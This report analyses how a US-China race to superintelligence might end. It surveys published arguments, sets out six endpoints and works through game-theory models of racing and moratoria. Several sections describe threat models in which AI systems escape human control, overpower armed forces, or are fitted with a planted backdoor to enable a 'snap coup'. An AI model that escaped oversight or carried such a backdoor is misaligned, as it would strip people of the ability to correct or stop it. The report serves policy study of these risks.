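# How a great-power race to superintelligence could end, and what would decide the outcome

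## The race, the powers in it and the ways it could end

A race to superintelligence is a contest between states to be first to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. Only the United States and China have the means to compete today. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about how near it is and whether current methods can produce it.

The prospect has nevertheless entered policy. In 2024 an advisory commission to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the two countries are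 racing, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little sign in China's public conduct that it is rushing.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could, for example, competently handle both a firm's accounts and a contract dispute. Some authors, such as Rendall and colleagues, require it to match the most competent humans. Such differences in definition probably explain part of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists.

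Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs already far exceed the best human players, and a superintelligent system would have the same margin in weapons design, persuasion and programming. Officials use the term more loosely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report of November 2026, uses "SI" as another name for AI, so a government that refers to superintelligence may not mean AI that far exceeds humans.

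An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could design a still better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. A toy calculation shows how the pace depends on whether each improvement is harder than the last. If the first generation of systems takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the second arrives in month 18, the third in month 21 and the fifth soon after month 23, and all later generations arrive before month 24. If each step is also twice as hard as the one before, the two effects cancel and a new generation arrives every twelve months.

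A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is enough power to impose one's will on all other actors and to keep that position. A state would have one if it could order every other government to switch off its data centres and enforce the order with little harm to itself. The American atomic monopoly after 1945 fell short because the Soviet Union built its own bomb within four years.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct powerful AI systems. This could happen without a revolt. For example, a country might let AI run its power grid and its army's logistics until switching the systems off would ruin the country. *Superintelligence* compares humans in this position to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on anything the gorillas do.

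A superpower here means a state that can compete at the frontier of AI on its own. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in GPU clusters (the linked processors that train and run AI models) and China had about 15 per cent, according to Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power*. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but the order of the top two is not in dispute.

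A middle power has economic, diplomatic or military weight but cannot compete at the frontier alone. Japan is an example, and Segal also lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India and South Korea. A "state" in this race includes both a government and a handful of private companies that it may or may not command. In the United States, for example, private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

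### Why a state might race

Racing for superintelligence makes sense only if states believe that whoever builds it first will gain a military and economic lead that no one else can close. States compete over many other technologies without believing that coming second would leave them under the winner's control.

The developed form of the belief comes from Bostrom's book. Katja Grace (2014) sets out the steps in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group. In past technological contests the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead normally decides little, because the followers catch up before the leader has gained much from it. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, the same lead matters much more. In the halving example above, if a laggard is six months behind, the leader is one generation ahead in month 12. Shortly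 after month 23 the leader has finished its fifth generation and the laggard only its first, although the laggard is still six months behind. The leader might then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem. He also expected that governments that saw an explosion coming would want to monitor the projects or take them over, which would turn a contest between laboratories into one between states.

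Bostrom thought a quick transition to superintelligence was more likely than most experts did. In the surveys he reports, the combined sample gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 per cent chance that it would within thirty. The researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply that Grace includes, objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea that a start-up could conquer the world, but a weaker one when the contestant is a superpower. The United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need a much smaller jump, though still a large one that China failed to match in time.

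Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, restated the case for policymakers in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the value of a technical lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition that was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

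The Gulf War shows what better technology does on a battlefield, but it does not show a decisive strategic advantage, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and its government survived the defeat. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also depends on a claim without precedent, that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy even a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sneaking in swarms of tiny drones and mass-producing missile interceptors. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if the attacker were superintelligent.

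Aschenbrenner's second argument is that a large lead makes safety easier, because a country two years ahead can slow down to check that its systems are under control, while a country only two months ahead cannot. He thinks a treaty between equals would be unstable, since either side could break out in secret and win. He therefore wants the United States to secure its lead first and then, once China sees that it cannot win, offer it non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan works only if China lets it happen. Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives to strike first, and a Chinese government that shared his beliefs would have strong reason to act before the United States made its offer.

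The belief can start a race even if it is false. When Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project in the early 1980s, several other countries responded by putting large sums into AI. According to Bostrom, the Japanese project and its foreign counterparts missed their objectives, and funding collapsed.

### Six endpoints

An endpoint is a situation in which the race is over and unlikely to restart soon. The table lists six candidates, and its last column gives an illustration of each, not a forecast.

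| Endpoint | How the race ends | What the world might look like a year later |
|---|---|---|
| One state's dominance | One state builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and stops every rival programme | The rival's government still sits, but it runs only the data centres that the winner allows |
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human direction, whichever state built them | No government can switch the systems off; people live on whatever terms the systems leave them, or have died |
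| Great-power war | A crisis, or an attack on AI facilities, grows into war between the superpowers | Chip plants and data centres lie in ruins, perhaps cities too, and neither side can train frontier systems |
| A lasting balance | Both superpowers reach similar capabilities and neither can disarm the other | Each side's deterrent still works, and a new model in one country causes no alarm in the other |
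| A negotiated halt or joint project | The powers agree to stop short of superintelligence, or to build it together | Inspectors count chips and visit data centres, or staff from both countries work under one command |
| A plateau | Progress stalls short of superintelligence despite heavy spending | Firms still sell AI and governments compete over trade and adoption, but few officials talk of a decisive lead |

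The table leaves out several outcomes that are stages of the race rather than ways it ends. A government that slows its programme for six months during an intelligence explosion, as Aschenbrenner suggests it might have to, is still racing. A stand-off in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's data centres (one version is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) could become a lasting balance or break down in the first crisis.

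One way to tell the two apart is by how much a country could gain by cheating. Aschenbrenner gives the example of nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would have gained it little. If each side had very few warheads, or if the technology were changing fast, the same programme could overturn the balance of power. A moratorium on superintelligence would carry that risk for as long as a hidden project could quickly finish building it.

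Other entries in the table can also turn out to be stages. AI research recovered from two "winters", which began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, so a plateau may last only until someone finds a better method. A second race may follow a war that leaves enough industry intact.

### What decides between them

Seven conditions do most of the work in arguments about which endpoint is likely.

- The speed of AI-driven AI research. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, small leads widen; if the problems get harder just as quickly, laggards stay in touch.
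- The size of the lead. Months matter only in relation to that speed, and theft of software or designs can erase them overnight.
- The visibility of progress. A rival that sees the leader pulling away can bargain or attack. One that cannot see may do nothing, or may panic over a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, escapes easy counting.
- The ability to control the systems. Without it the winner of the race wins nothing.
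- The survival of nuclear deterrence. While the laggard has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, the leader cannot simply dictate terms.
- The beliefs of leaders. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction will neither sprint for it nor go to war over it. For those who take it seriously, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) identifies the cost they attach to losing control as the key variable. That cost may be rising in Beijing: in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, as Thibodeau (2026) recounts in *Trump on superintelligence*, though the article did not call for a slowdown.
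- The ability to verify agreements, meaning the means by which states check that others keep them.

People who predict different endpoints usually disagree first about one or two of these conditions. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) traces this pattern through experts' public statements and identifies three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity loses control of superintelligence and dies out or never regains power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable.

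The first two camps both expect AI to automate AI research soon, and both expect the resulting systems to be powerful enough to overwhelm any human opposition. They disagree about whether engineers will learn to control such systems in time. Most adherents of the replacement doctrine doubt that progress will be so fast. But Amadori and colleagues also place essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, under that doctrine, even though both men predict dramatic progress within a few years. Those essays differ from the dominance doctrine on whether capability turns into the power to overthrow the existing order.

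The paper sorts statements into doctrines by judgement, without a survey, and two of its four authors work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines, and believers in dominance often give substantial odds to catastrophe. The doctrines also cover only three of the table's six outcomes: dominance, loss of control and, roughly, the plateau. War, a lasting balance and a negotiated halt have no matching doctrine, presumably because they depend less on what AI can do than on what governments see, believe and can check. The paper's conclusion touches on this. A state that holds the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop other countries' programmes, which a state that holds the replacement doctrine might see as unnecessary and provocative.

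### The evidence

Nobody has completed a race to superintelligence, so all the evidence about how one could end is indirect. Arguments and game-theory models draw conclusions from assumptions, and an error in the assumptions can make the conclusions wrong. Measurements of AI progress and experiments on AI behavior involve systems weaker than superintelligence. The historical cases involve weapons that could not improve themselves. War games and written scenarios record what their players and writers found plausible. The actions of the US and Chinese governments are the closest to direct evidence, but they reflect what leaders believe now, and a single dramatic breakthrough could change those beliefs.

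Extrapolating even a well-measured trend can give the wrong date. In 2014 Bostrom observed that Go programs were improving by about one dan, or expert rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the human champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in 2016. Over a longer period, forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. From the 1940s onwards, they kept predicting that human-level machines were about twenty years away.

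## The argument that an unrestrained race ends in dominance, loss of control or war

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) examines what the superpowers would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI development. It is by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, who also wrote the study of expert doctrines. They conclude that the superpowers would race for superintelligence, and that the race would end with one state dominant, AI out of human control, or a major war.

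### How the three endings follow

The argument starts from the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Without an agreement to stop them, both superpowers try to build it first. The four authors expect governments either to run the projects themselves or to back private companies with money and protection against foreign spies.

AI then takes over the main bottlenecks in AI research. From that point a country's rate of progress, and soon its military strength, depends on how good its best AI system is at AI research. Research also needs chips and electricity, but Amadori and colleagues suggest in the doctrines study that AI could ease shortages of both, perhaps by speeding up the design and production of better chips. The country with the best AI therefore improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow.

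The outcome depends first on how well the lagging state can judge the leader's progress. Suppose, for example, that the United States is ahead, and that Chinese intelligence can follow the American programme closely or progress is regular enough for anyone to extrapolate. Chinese leaders can then estimate when they will lose the ability to resist. The paper predicts that they would attack the American programme before that date, while their armed forces are still effective, and that a highly destructive war would follow.

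If the United States hides its programme well, or progress comes in jumps that nobody can forecast, China will not know when its last chance to act is. The programme then continues until the AI is powerful enough to defeat any opponent. If the United States controls that AI, it can use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme and make its position permanent. Otherwise, humans permanently lose control.

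| Does the laggard see defeat coming in time? | Does the leader control its AI? | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The attack comes before anyone finds out | War |
| No | Yes | One state's dominance |
| No | No | Loss of control |

The war in the first row ends the race only if neither side can rebuild its programme afterwards.

### If progress stalls first

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* separately considers the case in which AI progress stops before AI can automate AI research. Without that automation, no single factor decides the outcome, and the paper lists several dangers but offers no detailed forecast.

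AI well short of superintelligence might still break mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. A narrow system that could reliably track submarines might be enough. The military balance could therefore shift sharply even if AI capability plateaued, and a plateau would count as an endpoint of the race only if deterrence survived that shift.

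Automation could also cause mass unemployment and concentrate power among those who own the machines. Amadori and colleagues illustrate this with Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's idea of the "intelligence curse". Rulers of oil-rich states can live off oil revenue, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or grant them freedoms. If AI did most of the work in an advanced economy, the government could come to depend on its citizens just as little.

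The last danger on the list is mass manipulation by AI systems that tailor persuasive messages to each person. Democracies are especially vulnerable because they rely on public debate. Middle powers are more exposed to automation, since the leading AI companies are based in the superpowers. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on American or Chinese AI would find it hard to defy the government that could cut off the service.

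### Three barriers in front of the racer

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for racing also make a race self-defeating. It takes two assumptions from the advocates of racing without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the state that builds it first. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival.

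The military assumption requires AI to defeat nuclear deterrence and to improve military power very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. Katzke and Futerman argue that if all this is true, a racing state must get past three barriers in turn.

**War.** If an American project were about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, a rational and well-informed Chinese government would see the project as an existential threat. The government might attack data centres and chip plants with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, judging that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.

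Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape this danger, none of them attractive. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then China would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, but the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which China could monitor. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work.

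If Chinese spies can steal the American model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), the American lead disappears. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Tight security might also require the United States to put the whole project in a few places, which would make it easier to destroy.

**Loss of control.** Katzke and Futerman argue that the military assumption makes loss of control both more likely and more harmful, though they do not estimate how likely it is. An AI that can defeat the Chinese armed forces can also defeat the American ones if it escapes. The rapid improvement needed for a decisive advantage leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable successor. Competition also draws people and money away from research on control.

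A superintelligent system that could overpower foreign states could also overpower citizens, courts and parliaments at home. Its controllers, who might be one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, could use it to seize power. Amadori and colleagues call this a "snap coup" and note that an engineer or a foreign hacker could prepare one by planting a backdoor in the system.

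A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. An obedient superintelligence would remove that safeguard, so solving the control problem could make a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would need to place moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out those principles requires time and public debate, which a secret crash programme lacks.

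This barrier matters most to a country that races in the name of democracy. A one-party state has less of a barrier to lose, but its leaders would still have reason to fear that a faction or a laboratory might use the system against them.

### The racer's odds

The barriers come one after another, so a state's chance of success is the product of its chances of passing each. Suppose that a state has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war. If it does, it has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If it is first, it has a 70 per cent chance of keeping control, and if it keeps control, its leaders have a 70 per cent chance of using their power acceptably. Its overall chance of success is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent. Nobody has measured these figures, and the example shows only that a state with a fairly good chance of passing each barrier can still be unlikely to pass all four.

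A supporter of racing would reply that 20 per cent is not the right figure to look at, because the alternative to racing is that the rival wins. To test this reply we need the other outcomes too. If the rival is equally likely to keep control of its own system, the full set of results from a race is:

- war: 20 per cent
- loss of control, whoever built the AI: 24 per cent
- dominance by the rival: 28 per cent
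- victory followed by abuse of power at home: 8 per cent
- victory with acceptable use of power: 20 per cent

Suppose first that the rival will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. A state that drops out then has no chance of winning, so the racer's reply succeeds if domination by the rival is as bad as war or extinction. If domination is much less bad, the reply is weaker, because racing carries a 44 per cent chance of war or loss of control, while dropping out carries a 30 per cent chance of loss of control, and perhaps less if the rival slows down once nobody is chasing it.

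In reality the rival might also hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident that it can control it. If it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence instead, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. A government that regards those two results as equally bad will go ahead, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 20 per cent for refraining. A government could therefore knowingly gamble with human survival and still act rationally by its own standards.

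But in that example the United States has already come first and avoided war, while a government deciding whether to start a race still faces every barrier. With the illustrative figures above, racing from the start succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and restraint succeeds whenever the rival also refrains. If all bad outcomes are equally bad, racing is therefore the better choice only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to build superintelligence anyway. For a country on the verge of success, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

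The racer's reply is therefore weakest at the start of a race and strongest near the end. A government that puts off deciding whether to go ahead may later find the case for doing so much stronger.

The answer in the late example also depends on whether abuse of power at home counts as a failure. If it does, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the system would be used acceptably, building succeeds 63 per cent of the time and refraining 80 per cent, so refraining is better. A president who expected to control the system might not count this risk, even if the rest of the country would.

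The chance that the rival goes ahead also depends on what the first state does. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues restated the case against racing in October 2026. They warn that a country's rival could overtake it, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of AI. They only briefly mention concentration of power at home, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate barrier. Rendall and colleagues instead emphasise that at most one country can win, and that it may not be the United States.

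They also differ on how war might start, doubting that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. They accept that this could change if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

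They worry more about confusion. AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt a weaker state to automate its nuclear launches. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments might each believe they would win a war. A cyberattack might already have disabled one side's weapons without its knowledge. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin, because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

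In the three-outcome argument, a laggard attacks because it sees the leader's progress clearly, whereas Rendall and colleagues describe wars that start because neither side can see clearly. If both accounts are right, a leader cannot make a race safe simply by hiding or revealing its progress.

On loss of control, they argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the superpowers to cooperate on it. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several groups judge a danger separately and the least cautious group decides what happens to everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 65 per cent.

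Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could address this risk by building up a lead and then using part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would have the right goals, so it might never use the lead for safety. They add that China might feel forced to race if the United States acts as though a race is under way.

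### Weak points in the argument

The three-outcome argument depends on four premises, and each is open to dispute.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats the outcome of fast AI progress as easier to forecast than most of world politics, because AI capability would outweigh every other factor. Nuclear weapons are the main difficulty for this argument. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, it could give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligent system would struggle to undermine deterrence, partly because a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks.

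Factories matter as well. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, but Amadori and colleagues quote his warning that China, helped by its large industrial base, could take a commanding lead even if the two countries had equally good AI.

**Leads compound.** A lead grows without limit only if better AI keeps speeding up research, shortages do not slow the leader more than the laggard, and the laggard cannot copy the leader's work. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) write that some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to pull away gradually, because its rivals would have time to steal the technology or intervene, and the benefits would spread across borders.

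**The argument assumes that states see the stakes clearly.** The laggard attacks only if it notices that it is losing and believes that defeat would be permanent. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* recounts how American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test. Some senior US officials still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. A superintelligent system would leave no such trace, so neither side might know when the other had built one.

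IAPS judges that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the final stage took months or years, unless an unexpected breakthrough caused a sudden jump. But a laggard that noticed might still disagree with the leader about what superintelligence could do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, asks whether mutual assured destruction would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what nuclear weapons could do.

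Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with RAND. Rendall and colleagues cite her to support the idea that AGI might reduce wars that start from misperception. That benefit would have to arrive before the dangerous part of the race, because a government cannot use unfinished AGI to calm a crisis that its AGI programme has caused.

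The three-outcome argument assumes that nobody coordinates, so it cannot show that coordination will fail. It describes what its four authors expect without an agreement, and they want governments to make one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if loss of control would be harmful enough. Amadori and his co-authors later relaxed the no-coordination assumption in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that would not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. The paper warns that without such an agreement, middle powers may be left with the Vassal's Wager.

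Even an uncoordinated race could end differently. If leads do not compound, or if nuclear deterrence survives, the leader may never be able to disarm the laggard, and the laggard may never face a last chance to attack. The two superpowers could then settle into a lasting balance without an agreement.

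## Game-theory models of when states race and when they stop

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to work out when two self-interested governments would voluntarily stop racing, a possibility the three-outcome argument left out. In most of the models, the answer depends on whether a state that races alone gains more from its better chance of winning than it loses from the added risk of disaster.

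### Payoffs, best responses and stable outcomes

A payoff is a number that shows how much a player values an outcome. Suppose the United States and China must each choose to stop or race, with the American payoffs below. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here the American best response is always to race, because the US gets 4 rather than 3 if China stops, and 1 rather than 0 if China races. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. If China's payoffs mirror the American ones, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The only stable outcome is that both race and get 1, although both would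 get 3 if they both stopped.

Now suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2. Each state then does best to stop if its rival stops, but still does best to race if its rival races. The outcomes where both stop and where both race are therefore stable. This is a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game or a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to stop if it is sure that the other will.

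In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by breaking a treaty even when it knows that the other side is complying, so the treaty needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, a government that is certain of the other's compliance has no reason to cheat, so the treaty mainly needs to provide that certainty. Katzke and Futerman classify the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether a government would do better by racing while the other side complies than by complying too.

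### From cutting corners to national strategy

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the founding model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The risk of disaster depends on the teams' capabilities, what they know about each other, and how much each would mind if another won (their "enmity"). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. For example, a team that sees a rival just behind it has a reason to skip a safety test.

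In the 2016 model, the harm from a disaster cannot exceed the benefit of winning, so the model leaves out a government that would like to win but would much rather lose than see humanity die out.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined how states' uncertainty about each other's capabilities affects investment in safety, and how changing what each side knows can promote cooperation.

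Both of these models are about how carefully a competitor develops AI. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask why a government would hurry. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risk. One country builds AGI first and gets a payoff A, while the other adopts the technology later and gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, less than a half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

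When the rival is cautious, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. A shared cost of 1 makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 4 makes it a trust dilemma. Governments could also change the game by sharing the benefits of AGI. If sharing raised the second mover's payoff from 2 to 8, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.6, and even a shared cost of 1 would make restraint stable.

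Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however large c is, because once one country accelerates, both countries bear c in full, and the other can't reduce it by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

They also model a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if steady development yields more in the meantime than accelerating alone. In the example with a shared cost of 1, steady development must yield only about 0.16 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, but 1.4 more if the chance is 50 per cent. A deal that holds while AGI looks distant could therefore fail as AGI gets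 closer.

Caution may not be more beneficial in the interim, since a country that accelerates may also sell better AI products sooner. Each country could instead keep to the baseline pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This works only if each can detect the other's acceleration and enough rounds remain for the punishment to matter. The threat would therefore do little to deter a government that expects to build AGI in the current round.

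*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, gives states a more hostile option, which is to sabotage each other. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

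Repetition can therefore help in the RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues, but it does harm in Root's RAND paper. This may be because a patient country collects a return each round in the first model, whereas a country that holds back in the second may be sabotaged each round. This suggests that restraint in the real race depends partly on whether the two governments can stop attacking each other's programmes.

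### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six co-authors, presents the fullest model of a moratorium. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Unlike the 2016 model, this one allows for a catastrophe whose harm far exceeds the benefit of winning.

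Two states each choose to race or to pause. The result is a safe win worth 1, a safe loss worth 1 − W, or a catastrophe worth −C to both. Five quantities describe the contest:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The leader's advantage in computing power, research and economic size; 0 means the states are level |
| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (winner takes all) |
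| C | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a safe win worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty: the higher it is, the less a lead settles who wins |
| s | Safety: the chance that a winner avoids catastrophe, set at 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race |

The authors chose 0.85 in the light of surveys of AI researchers. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

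The laggard's chance is 1 − P. If the states are level, each has a 50 per cent chance. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance.

A state that races against a pausing rival gains speed by giving up safety. This boost, b = (1 − s)/σ, raises the state's chance of winning from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−b)). When s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and the chance of winning for a state level with its rival rises from 50 to 82 per cent.

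The authors then work out how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state pauses in reply to a rival that pauses if:

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × Q − 1

It pauses even if the rival races if:

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × Q − 1

Q differs between the leader and the laggard, so these two conditions produce four thresholds. The paper plots the thresholds on charts. The values here were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas, with s at 0.85 throughout and, unless stated otherwise, σ at 0.1 and W at 1.

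If one of two evenly matched states pauses, the other can raise its chance of a safe win from 50 to about 70 per cent by racing, but racing also creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile for that state unless C, the badness of a catastrophe relative to the goodness of a safe win, is at least 1.6.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 per cent but reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. A state would pause on those terms only if C were above about 8.9.

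Roussel and his co-authors call the four possible patterns "worlds". In **Preemption**, both states race. In **Trust**, both racing and both pausing are stable, so the states face a trust dilemma. In **Subversion**, the leader pauses while the laggard races. In **Safe Harmony**, only a mutual pause is stable. The table shows the values of C that produce each world.

| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
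|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level states | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Level states, W = 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Level states, σ = 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Leader ahead by Δ = 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The second row shows that states stop more readily if losing is less terrible. A promise by the likely winner to share the benefits would have this effect if the other state believed it. In the third row, higher uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to decide the contest, so racing is less attractive.

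With a lead of 0.2, the leader is so likely to win safely that it soon has no reason to cut corners. The laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 per cent chance if it alone races, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6.

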